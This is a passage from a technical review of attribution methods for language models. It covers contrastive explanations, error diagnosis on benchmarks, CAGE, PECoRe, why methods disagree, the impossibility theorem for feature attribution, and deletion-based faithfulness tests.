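Gradient times input is linear in the explained quantity, so its contrastive map is the map for *y* minus the map for *a*. Subtracting maps doesn't work for the gradient's L1 norm. If an input token's gradients for the two logits are (3, 0) and (0, 3), each has a norm of 3, so subtracting the maps would give 0. The gradient of the logit difference is (3, −3), which has a norm of 6.

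When GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary gradient times input highlighted the preceding word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive version highlighted "dog" when used to explain why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" when the alternative was "walking".

The same formulas work for both the source and the prefix of a translation system. In one of Yin and Neubig's examples, a model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" chose "votre", the formal word for "your". The ordinary map highlighted only English words, which can't explain the formality. The map contrasting "votre" with the informal "ton" highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez" in the French prefix, which are also formal.

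### Grammar tests and a user study

To test the idea more systematically, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one word makes the difference between correct and incorrect grammar. An example is "Many teenagers were helping themselves", paired with a version that ends in "herself". A rule for each construction marks the word that settles the matter, in this case "teenagers", and a good map should rank it highly. The table shows the average of one divided by that word's rank. The averages cover the 11 constructions with published scores:

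| Method | GPT-2, one token | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, one token | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The random scores do well because the sentences are short. Most of the contrastive gains are small, and contrastive gradient times input was no better than random scores on GPT-Neo.

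On GPT-2, the results also varied with the distance between the decisive word and the target, which the averages don't show. In seven constructions, the decisive word stood at least two tokens before the target on average, and the contrastive version was better with all three methods. In the other four, it usually stood right before the target, as in "this mouse", and both gradient methods did worse with the contrast. Ordinary gradient times input tends to favour the preceding token anyway, and that token is the right answer in these sentences.

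GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are old models, and agreement with a grammar rule tests only plausibility. Asking a more precise question also does not make an unreliable method reliable. In Arras and colleagues' verb test, where the task was also to explain a difference between two logits, gradient times input did little better than chance.

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the maps help people predict a model's choice. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "son" and "brother", and had to guess which one GPT-2 preferred. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the examples, so participants could not succeed merely by knowing the right word. Each condition in the table covers about 800 guesses:

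| Explanation shown | Correct guesses (%) | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong (%) | Rated useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 63.1 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive leave-one-out | 64.6 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

The contrast improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.050). When GPT-2 was wrong, participants did little better than chance with any of the maps. Ratings for leave-one-out rose much more than accuracy did, so the contrastive maps seem to have convinced participants more than they informed them.

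A contrastive map explains only why the model chose the target word over one particular alternative, so an analyst who picks an unsuitable alternative learns about the wrong decision. Yin and Neubig compared maps for up to 10,000 alternatives to the same target word and grouped the alternatives whose maps were similar. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". For "black", one group contained colours and another contained nationalities and regions. An analyst may therefore learn much the same from any alternative within a group, but not from one in another group.

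### Diagnosing benchmark failures

When a model makes a mistake, the natural token to compare with the wrong one is a token that would have avoided the mistake. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to attribute the logit difference between these two tokens to the input, for failures from four standard benchmarks. Input tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards the wrong token, and those with negative scores pushed it towards the better one.

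Here, "error token" means the first generated token at which the model left a correct path. Four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each proposed a token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, two or more models picked exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%.

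For the alternative, Tan and colleagues looked through the failing model's ten likeliest tokens at that position and took the highest-ranked one that led back to a correct answer. If there was none, they looked at the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and after that chose a token by hand. They also required the logit of the wrong token to exceed that of the alternative by more than 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as likely. Most failures did not yield such a pair:

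| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Clean pair found | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Using tools as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The failures came from Qwen3-4B on GAIA2 and from Qwen3-0.6B on the other benchmarks. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of all failures were excluded because no single alternative token corrected the model's output. On EvalPlus, the largest group was excluded at an earlier step because 43% of failures had no identifiable error token. The method therefore applies to a minority of failures, probably those with a simple, local cause.

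Which alternative is used seems to matter less than having one. Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same.

Two people then judged whether each heatmap revealed a cause. It did in most of the clean cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but the exact proportion is uncertain because the paper's counts don't match. The table's percentages imply about 145 clean cases on the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, but an appendix lists only 57. The heatmap revealed a cause in 34 of those (60%).

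The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. In one IFEval case, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. When the comma was contrasted with "and", the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score. In Qwen3-4B its score was clearly negative, as expected if the instruction counted against the comma. Other failures showed that the model had given too much weight to an irrelevant token, often while giving too little to a relevant one.

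When the heatmap didn't explain the model's choice, Tan and colleagues built a graph of how relevance passed between positions from layer to layer. In one case, the user had asked the model to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request but then began copying the user's next instruction, which started with "First". The heatmap showed strong scores on both sides. In the graph, "First" made several large contributions to the last position in layers 18 to 23, which together outweighed those of the brackets. This shows where in the network the wrong token came to outweigh the right one, but not why the model went on copying.

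### Why mathematics resisted

MATH had the highest rate of clean pairs, but many of its failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B had written that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4 and continued with the digit 0, although the correct next digit was 1. A heatmap can show that the model read 1.0175 and 20, as it would in a correct calculation, but not what it did wrong with them. Tan and colleagues suspect that tracing such a calculation would require analysing individual units, whereas their graphs add up all the entries of each hidden vector. In another MATH case, most of the relevance came from the marker at the start of the sequence and hardly any from the reasoning.

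The diagnoses also depend on the annotators' judgement. At first, the two annotators agreed on whether the heatmap or the graph explained a failure in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed the categories, their agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%. A diagnosis that a token received too little weight also depends on AttnLRP having measured that weight correctly. An instruction can have a low score because the model ignored it or because the method missed its effect.

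Tan and colleagues then examined the same IFEval failures in larger Qwen3 models, most of which gave the correct token the higher logit. The scores of the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far all became more negative, which they take as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But AttnLRP's scores add up roughly to the logit difference, so the total has to turn negative once the correct token has the higher logit, whatever the reason. Only the distribution among the three parts is informative. It fits their interpretation, because the instruction's score was not negative in the 0.6B model and was clearly negative in the larger ones.

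They found a similar shift during the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think. The largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The same caution about totals applies, because the logit differences also fell then.

### Adding up the scores for a passage

Many errors build up over several steps rather than coming from a single wrong token. Users also often want an explanation for a whole sentence or answer. The simplest way to explain a passage is to attribute each of its tokens separately and add up each prompt token's scores. Walker and Ewetz call this row attribution, because each generated token has a row in the attribution table. This method ignores the scores on generated tokens, so it misses any influence that reached the passage through earlier generated text.

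Suppose that a model writes an intermediate step and then an answer, and that the prompt has two tokens, A and B. An attribution method gives these shares:

| Explained text | A | B | Intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Judging by the direct scores for the answer, B matters twice as much as A. But the answer depends mostly on the intermediate step, which in turn depends mostly on A. Passing the step's share of 0.7 back to the prompt gives

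$$\text{A: } 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.73, \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27$$

A now has nearly three times the score of B. The direct scores are still correct, but they measure only how the prompt affects the answer when the intermediate step stays the same. A developer usually needs the total influence to find which fact in the prompt led to a wrong answer.

### Passing influence back with CAGE

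Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), does this calculation for texts of any length. It starts with a table *T* from any attribution method, where $T_{ij}$ is the score of token *j* for generated token *i*. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales each row to add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, T_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, T_{ik})}$$

The rows of the prompt tokens contain only zeros, since the model did not generate them. The total influence is

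$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. *A* contains the direct influence, $A^2$ the influence through one intermediate token, $A^3$ through two, and so on. The series ends after a finite number of terms because tokens can influence only later ones. In the example, the answer's row in *A* has 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, its row in $A^2$ has 0.63 and 0.07, and the sums are again 0.73 and 0.27. To explain a passage, CAGE adds up the passage's rows in *Y*.

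CAGE discards negative scores, so its explanations leave out tokens that counted against what the model wrote. Walker and Ewetz discard these scores because they would change sign repeatedly as they passed through the graph.

The rescaling also gives the prompt full credit for every generated token. Even if a model answers a question about a capital city from what it learned in training, the scores of the prompt tokens still add up to one. CAGE can therefore show which parts of the prompt mattered most, but not whether the prompt as a whole mattered much.

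CAGE assumes that influence mixes in fixed proportions. Suppose an intermediate sentence gives a dog's weight, which comes from A, and its colour, which comes from B. If the final answer uses only the colour, CAGE still passes part of the credit to A, because it treats the sentence as a uniform mixture of its sources. Scoring single tokens instead of sentences would reduce this problem, but a token's vector can also contain information from several sources. Attention rollout makes much the same assumption about layers. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction and do not claim that it follows the model's internal computation.

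### How well CAGE works

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They scored whole sentences and filled the table using five attribution methods. One method, context length probing, replaces a sentence and measures how much the model's whole output distribution shifts. The perturbation method also replaces one sentence at a time but measures the drop in log-probability.

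Math, one of the datasets, consists of short arithmetic problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted among the original sentences. The model generated its reasoning and an answer, and the attribution was computed for the last sentence it generated. Each original sentence should get a similar share of the credit. Coverage is the proportion of original sentences whose share was between half and one and a half times an equal share. With four original sentences, that range is 12.5% to 37.5%.

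In a second test, they deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and recorded the probability of the original output after each deletion. A smaller area under this curve is better, because it means that the highest-scored sentences mattered most. The averages over the four models on Math were:

| Attribution method | Coverage, row | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion area, row | Deletion area, CAGE |
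|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Context length probing | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Perturbation | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method, by 40% on average. The paper's abstract presents the 40% as a gain in faithfulness, but the deletion test measures faithfulness more directly, and its average gain was 16% on Math and 11% on the other two datasets. CAGE did beat row attribution on the deletion test in all 120 comparisons, which covered three datasets, four models, five methods and two ways of calculating the area.

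Coverage may favour CAGE for a reason unrelated to the model's reasoning. Coverage is higher when credit is spread evenly, and passing scores through several intermediate sentences tends to even them out. The measure also depends on the assumption that every original sentence contributed equally, which nobody checked in the models themselves. The deletion test doesn't have this problem, but it scores the original output rather than new reasoning generated after each deletion, so it can't show whether the model would have reached a different answer without the deleted sentence.

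Indirect influence can be hard to interpret, as one of Walker and Ewetz's examples shows. They gave a model five facts, and its response listed the second, third and fifth. When they used CAGE to explain the last two items, it attributed them partly to the second fact, although neither item repeats it. They conclude that the model was keeping track of the facts it had already used. That is possible, but CAGE would attribute the later items partly to the second fact whenever they depended on the first item in the list for any reason, even just its format.

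Walker and Ewetz dropped the first two assumptions in a smaller test on 100 questions from MorehopQA, which require several steps of reasoning. With the perturbation method on Qwen3 8B, the deletion area was 0.241 for row attribution and 0.186 for CAGE. CAGE's area rose to 0.212 without the rescaling and to 0.214 when it kept negative scores as well. But with attention times integrated gradients, CAGE did slightly better without the rescaling (0.346 compared with 0.351). The rescaling is therefore not essential for every method, although in one example the scores grew out of control without it.

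The comparisons provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning. The main tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and in Walker and Ewetz's arithmetic example, the answer is the ninth sentence the model wrote. In a trace of several hundred sentences, CAGE would multiply many uncertain scores, and errors in the original table could accumulate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' AT2 avoids this by attributing the final answer directly to the reasoning, but it does not trace the answer back to the prompt.

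### Finding the tokens that depend on the context

Many tokens in a long answer would be the same without the document or conversation the model was given, and explaining them mostly adds noise. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces PECoRe, a method that first looks for the tokens that depend on the context and then explains only those.

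PECoRe has the model generate a text with the context and then reads off the probabilities of the same text without it. For each position, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions *P* and *Q*, or a simpler measure such as the change in the chosen token's probability:

$$D = \sum_v P(v \mid \text{with context}) \log \frac{P(v \mid \text{with context})}{Q(v \mid \text{without context})}$$

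In the tests, a token counted as context-dependent if its value was at least one standard deviation above the average for the text. An attribution method then traces each of these tokens back to the context.

In one example, a system translates into French a question about whether "they" are at the hotel. With the preceding sentences as context, it writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", using the feminine "elles". Without that context, it would continue "Sont-" with the masculine "ils". Comparing the two provides the alternative token, so an analyst doesn't have to choose one.

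Sarti and colleagues tried two explained quantities with the gradient norm. One was the difference between the token's probabilities with and without the context. The second probability has no gradient with respect to the context, because the context is not in that input, so this is the same as explaining the ordinary probability. The other was the divergence *D*, whose gradient for a context token *c* is

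$$\nabla_c D = \sum_v \log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}\, \nabla_c P(v)$$

Each vocabulary token is weighted by how much the context changed its probability. For the pronoun, "elles" and "ils" would have large weights with opposite signs, while a token that is equally likely with or without the context would have zero weight. The divergence therefore works as a contrastive explanation in which the alternative is everything the model might have written without the context.

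The tests used 650 English–French translations in which people had marked the context-dependent words and the words in the context that determine them. The translation systems were encoder-decoder models from before 2025. The divergence identified the marked words at least as well as measures based on the chosen token alone. The share of gradient scores that fell on the context performed poorly, so a token can depend on one crucial word in the context even if most of its attribution lies outside the context.

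Both gradient versions were more robust than attention at tracing a token back to the context. The performance of the best single attention head dropped the most when PECoRe had to find the context-dependent tokens itself instead of taking them from the annotators. All these results measure agreement with people, so they assess only plausibility.

They also show why the first step is useful. The largest bilingual system chose the correct pronoun in 83% of the examples in one dataset, but it did so because of the context in only 58%. In the other correct cases, it would have chosen the same pronoun without the context, often because it defaults to masculine forms. An annotator who explained those choices by the context would be wrong about the model.

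PECoRe can also find errors that nobody thought to look for. A system translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced the colon to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. Without the context, the system wrote just "26".

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) applies the same two steps to systems that search for documents and then answer a question from them. Its method, MIRAGE, finds the answer tokens whose predictions shift when the documents are present, then uses gradients or another attribution method to trace the shift to words in particular documents, which the system can then cite. A more common approach uses a separate model to check whether a document supports the finished answer. This finds plausible sources, but not necessarily the ones the answer came from. ContextCite also traces answers to their sources,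 but does so by deleting sentences at random.

PECoRe and MIRAGE keep the generated prefix when they remove the context, so they can miss a fact that the answer repeats from its own earlier text. CAGE could trace the repetition back to the document if the attribution method gave the first mention a high score.

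## Why do the methods disagree?

Attribution methods can rank tokens in opposite orders even when they explain a single attention head that reads only two tokens. Suppose that the head gives "The" a weight of 0.9 and "black" a weight of 0.1, and that their value vectors are single numbers, 0.1 and 5. The head's output is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59. Four methods give these scores:

| Score | The | black |
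|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight times value | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | −4.41 | 0.49 |
| Shapley value | −2.16 | 2.75 |

Leave-one-out masks one token at a time, so the softmax gives all the weight to the other. Masking "The" raises the output to 5, so its score is 0.59 − 5 = −4.41. Masking "black" lowers the output to 0.1, so its score is 0.59 − 0.1 = 0.49. The Shapley value also requires an output for the head with both tokens masked, and the table uses 0.

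"The" ranks higher by attention weight and "black" by weighted value. In leave-one-out "The" has by far the larger effect, and the effect is negative. If *o* is the head's output, the leave-one-out score of token *i* is

$$s_i = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(v_i - o)$$

so it depends on how far the token's value lies from the output. "The" adds almost nothing itself, but it takes up weight that would otherwise go to "black".

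Each score correctly measures a different quantity. The attention weight shows where the head read from, the weighted value shows what each token added to the sum, and leave-one-out shows what the head would have produced without the token. People go wrong only when they use one score in place of another, for example by concluding from the attention weight of 0.9 that "The" raised the output.

### How much they disagree in practice

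You and colleagues measured how closely four methods match leave-one-out on BERT sentiment classifiers, which are encoder-only. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these effects with each method's scores:

| Method | SST, short texts | IMDB, long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
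| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Only CP-LRP on SST came moderately close. You et al. suspect that its advantage shrinks on IMDB because words in longer texts are more correlated. Part of the disagreement may come from how they rescaled the maps for comparison. They made each map sum to one. If they did this by dividing by the signed total, they reversed every sign in any map whose total was negative.

Methods also seem to disagree more on Transformers than on simpler networks. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and others on two kinds of text classifier. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between methods that don't use attention was 0.43 on a recurrent BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT, an encoder-only Transformer. Without ties, a τ of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% by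 chance. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on one set of film reviews, τ fell from 0.87 on the BiLSTM to 0.05 on DistilBERT.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested six methods on a recurrent network that sorts news by topic. They compared each method's 11 highest-scored words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both lists. That is a strict measure, since two random rankings of 44 words would match on only about 2%. Gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, regardless of order, compared with 25% for random rankings.

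In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) ranked the sentences of news articles by adding up their token scores. On 500 BBC articles summarized by BART, an encoder-decoder model, attention and DeepLIFT agreed most, sharing 75% of their top 11 sentences. Attention and LIME agreed least. The articles averaged 431 words, or perhaps 20 sentences, so even random rankings would share about half of their top 11.

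In Arras and colleagues' verb test on Llama-3.2 1B, a decoder-only model, AttnLRP ranked the subject among its top two tokens in 88% of sentences, while gradient times input did so in 37%. The two methods must therefore have picked a different top two in at least 51% of sentences.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so they looked for conflicts in the top features, their order and their signs. In a separate survey, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

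### Different questions

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and relevance propagation all give feature *i* the same score, $w_i x_i$, when the model is linear ($f = \sum_i w_i x_i$) and the baseline is zero. These methods can differ only to the extent that the model is nonlinear, which fits the lower agreement that Neely and colleagues found on the Transformer.

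The plain gradient differs even here, because it gives the sensitivity $w_i$ instead of the contribution $w_i x_i$. Krishna and colleagues found the same division in models of tabular data. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Changing the settings doesn't remove this kind of disagreement, so the analyst has to choose whether to measure sensitivity or contribution.

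### Tokens that interact

Methods that agree on every linear model can still divide a joint effect differently. Take $f = x_1 x_2 + x_3$ with the input (2, 3, 4), a baseline of zero and an output of 10:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 4 |

All four calculations are exact and use the same baseline, yet $x_3$ ranks last in two of them and first in the other two. Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ eliminates the whole product, so leave-one-out credits each with the full 6, while the Shapley value splits the 6 between them. When tokens are redundant, such as two mentions of the dog's colour, leave-one-out gives them lower scores than the Shapley value does.

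Treating $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one feature would make leave-one-out, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree, but in a long prompt the analyst often doesn't know which tokens to group.

### Settings

Some disagreement comes from choices that have little to do with the method's name:

- **Baseline.** In the two-token head, an analyst could remove a token by setting its value to zero without changing the attention weights. Leave-one-out would then give 0.09 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking from masking.
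- **Aggregation.** Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, rated methods from 0 to 1 on an average of five properties, including agreement with human annotations and faithfulness. For a BERT classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, gradient times input got 0.36 with the mean over embedding entries and 0.80 with the norm. Random scores got 0.20. The mean ranks tokens exactly as the signed dot product does.
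- **Sign and normalization.** Taking absolute values of the leave-one-out scores −4.41 and 0.49 and rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.9 and 0.1, the same as the attention weights. Stretching the signed scores to the range from 0 to 1, as Aswani and Shetty's display tool does, gives 0 and 1 instead. The token with the largest effect then appears to have none.

Analysts can remove these differences by using the same explained quantity, baseline, aggregation and treatment of signs for every method. Nguyen found that changing the explained quantity alone can reorder the tokens considerably. Consistent settings make a comparison fair, but they don't show which settings suit the question.

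### Approximation error

Gradient SHAP resembles integrated gradients but averages over randomly sampled baselines and points on the path, so the two should largely agree. In Neely and colleagues' tests, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.65 to 0.97 on a BiLSTM, depending on the dataset, but only 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT. Random sampling probably accounts for part of the disagreement and the different baselines for the rest. Taking more samples would reduce only the sampling error.

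A linear approximation causes errors that more computation cannot fix. In the two-token head, "The" has an attention score of 2.2 and the other token has a score of 0, which the softmax converts to weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The output's slope with respect to the score of "The" is −0.44, so a linear estimate predicts that lowering this score to 0 would raise the output by 0.97. The output actually rises by 1.96, and masking "The" raises it by 4.41.

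You et al. blame such errors for much of the gap between leave-one-out and AttnLRP, which approximates the softmax linearly. When they held attention weights fixed in one layer at a time, as CP-LRP does, agreement with leave-one-out improved most in several middle and later layers.

CP-LRP's advantage is unexpected given the two-token head, where the method holds the attention weights fixed, gives "The" 0.09 and misses the effect of −4.41 entirely. Ignoring changes in attention may have done less harm in these classifiers than estimating them badly, but the experiment covered only BERT and does not establish this for text generators. It also does not separate approximation error from the other causes of disagreement. For example, the correlation of −0.05 for integrated gradients may partly reflect a baseline that differs from masking.

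### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method can satisfy two common axioms and still give wrong answers about how a model responds to changes in its input.

A pair of models with a single feature shows why. The baseline is *x* = 0 and the actual input is *x* = 1:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \min(3x,\ 2-x)$$

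Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models, because the scores have to add up to the change in the output. But increasing *x* slightly from 1 raises $f_A$ and lowers $f_B$. The score depends only on the difference between the outputs at the baseline and the input, so it doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at either point.

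The theorem extends this to many features under the following conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.
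- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose that an analyst uses a feature's score to decide whether the model shows behaviour A or behaviour B, such as rising or falling. Let $p_A$ be the probability of a correct decision for the least favourable model with behaviour A, and $p_B$ the same for behaviour B. Then for every decision rule,

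$$p_A + p_B \le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves ½ + ½. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear, so the theorem applies to both. A positive score from either method does not guarantee that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero score does not guarantee that the output ignores the feature. The plain gradient correctly shows how the output responds to a change in the feature if the change is small enough. In the example, the gradient is 1 for $f_A$ and −1 for $f_B$.

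The failures also occur outside specially constructed models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time for simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with random *a*. In experiments with small networks, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on nearly all of the five tabular and three image datasets. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

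It is unclear how far this result applies to language models. The experiments included none, and the inequality concerns the worst case over all models in a class, so scores from one trained model may still be informative. The theorem also assumes that features vary over a range. Embedding entries do, but users rarely ask about small changes to one. They usually want to know what happens when a word is missing, and a word can only be present or absent.

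A similar ambiguity exists even for two-state features, because repeated facts and jointly necessary clues can have identical Shapley values. The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out, attention weights or gradient norms, because they are not complete, but that is not evidence in their favour.

### Testing the behaviour directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. Suppose that the question is whether the output moves by at least 0.01 when one feature increases by up to 0.05, and that the output can never change faster than the feature. Their formula for *n* randomly chosen values gives a detection probability of

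$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^{n}$$

Five runs are enough for 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together, and is estimated at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

Many questions about generated text can be answered with few model runs. To find out whether a model would still write "noir" if the source said "white", a developer can replace "black" with "white" and run the model once, which tests this at least as well as any attribution score. Attribution is more useful when a prompt has thousands of tokens and the developer doesn't know which replacement to try.

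### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

Jain and Wallace judged attention weights by their agreement with other methods, and later papers used similar comparisons to support new methods. Neely and colleagues object that this assumes a single ideal ranking. A ranking captures only part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. If agreement were the right test, at most one of the methods they tested on DistilBERT could be close to correct. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that if established methods don't correlate with one another on a Transformer, there is little reason to expect attention to correlate with them.

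A low correlation with leave-one-out doesn't mean that a method is bad at finding groups of important tokens. You et al. removed tokens cumulatively from IMDB reviews, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap indicates a better ranking. The gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP and only 3.14 for leave-one-out, although the two methods' scores had a correlation of just 0.26.

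Methods can also agree because they share an assumption. In the one-feature example, every complete method gives both $f_A$ and $f_B$ a score of 1, so their agreement doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling. Agreement between integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, or between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, is weaker evidence than agreement between methods that work in unrelated ways.

Agreement can increase without any explanation becoming more accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers part of the training objective, so developers can adjust it. Aswani and Shetty split each article into groups of related sentences and explained a separate summary of each group, which significantly reduced disagreement. But the model was then summarizing different texts, and rankings of fewer sentences overlap more by chance, so the result does not show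 that the explanations of the original summary were any better.

Agreement with an outside ranking has a similar weakness. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) evaluated attributions for text classifiers built on Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B against GPT-4.1's ranking of the words that justify each label. Human rankings overlapped reasonably well with GPT-4.1's, at 0.54 to 0.70 on a scale up to 1. But GPT-4.1's ranking is the same for all three classifiers, even if they relied on different words, so agreement with it measures plausibility.

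Averaging helps when the scores are independent estimates of the same quantity. Averaging four independent runs of Shapley sampling, for example, halves the random error of a single run. Averaging does not remove an error that all the estimates share, and if the scores measure different quantities, their average may not measure any of them. In the two-token head, "The" ranks first by attention weight and second by weighted value. Averaging the ranks produces a tie, even though masking "The" would change the output nine times as much as masking "black".

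Agreement is most useful for checking a method that needs little compute against a direct test. If gradients match the measured effects of deletion on a sample of prompts, a developer has some reason to use gradients instead of deletion on similar prompts. Disagreement can also be informative when the methods use the same settings. For example, if a token's leave-one-out score is near zero but its Shapley value is clearly positive, the prompt probably contains the same information elsewhere.

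## How is faithfulness tested, and which methods pass?

Researchers test attribution scores against the model's behaviour, because different methods can agree and all be wrong. In most tests, they remove tokens in order of their scores and record how the output changes.

Suppose that a model translating "The dog is black." gives "noir" a probability of 0.9 with the full sentence and 0.1 with an empty one. Map A ranks the words "black", "dog", "is", "The", and map B ranks them "is", "The", "dog", "black". A tester removes words from the full sentence, or adds them to the empty one, starting with each map's top word:

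| Number of words removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, removing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Map B, removing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Map A, adding | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Map B, adding | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

The removal rows are deletion curves and the addition rows are insertion curves. A good map's deletion curve falls early and its insertion curve rises early, so map A wins both tests.

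Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues defined in 2020, look at one point on each curve. If $T_k$ is the set of the *k* highest-scored tokens,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

With *k* = 1, map A has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Map B has 0.1 and 0.8, respectively. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the top tokens, and low sufficiency is good because it means those tokens were nearly enough on their own.

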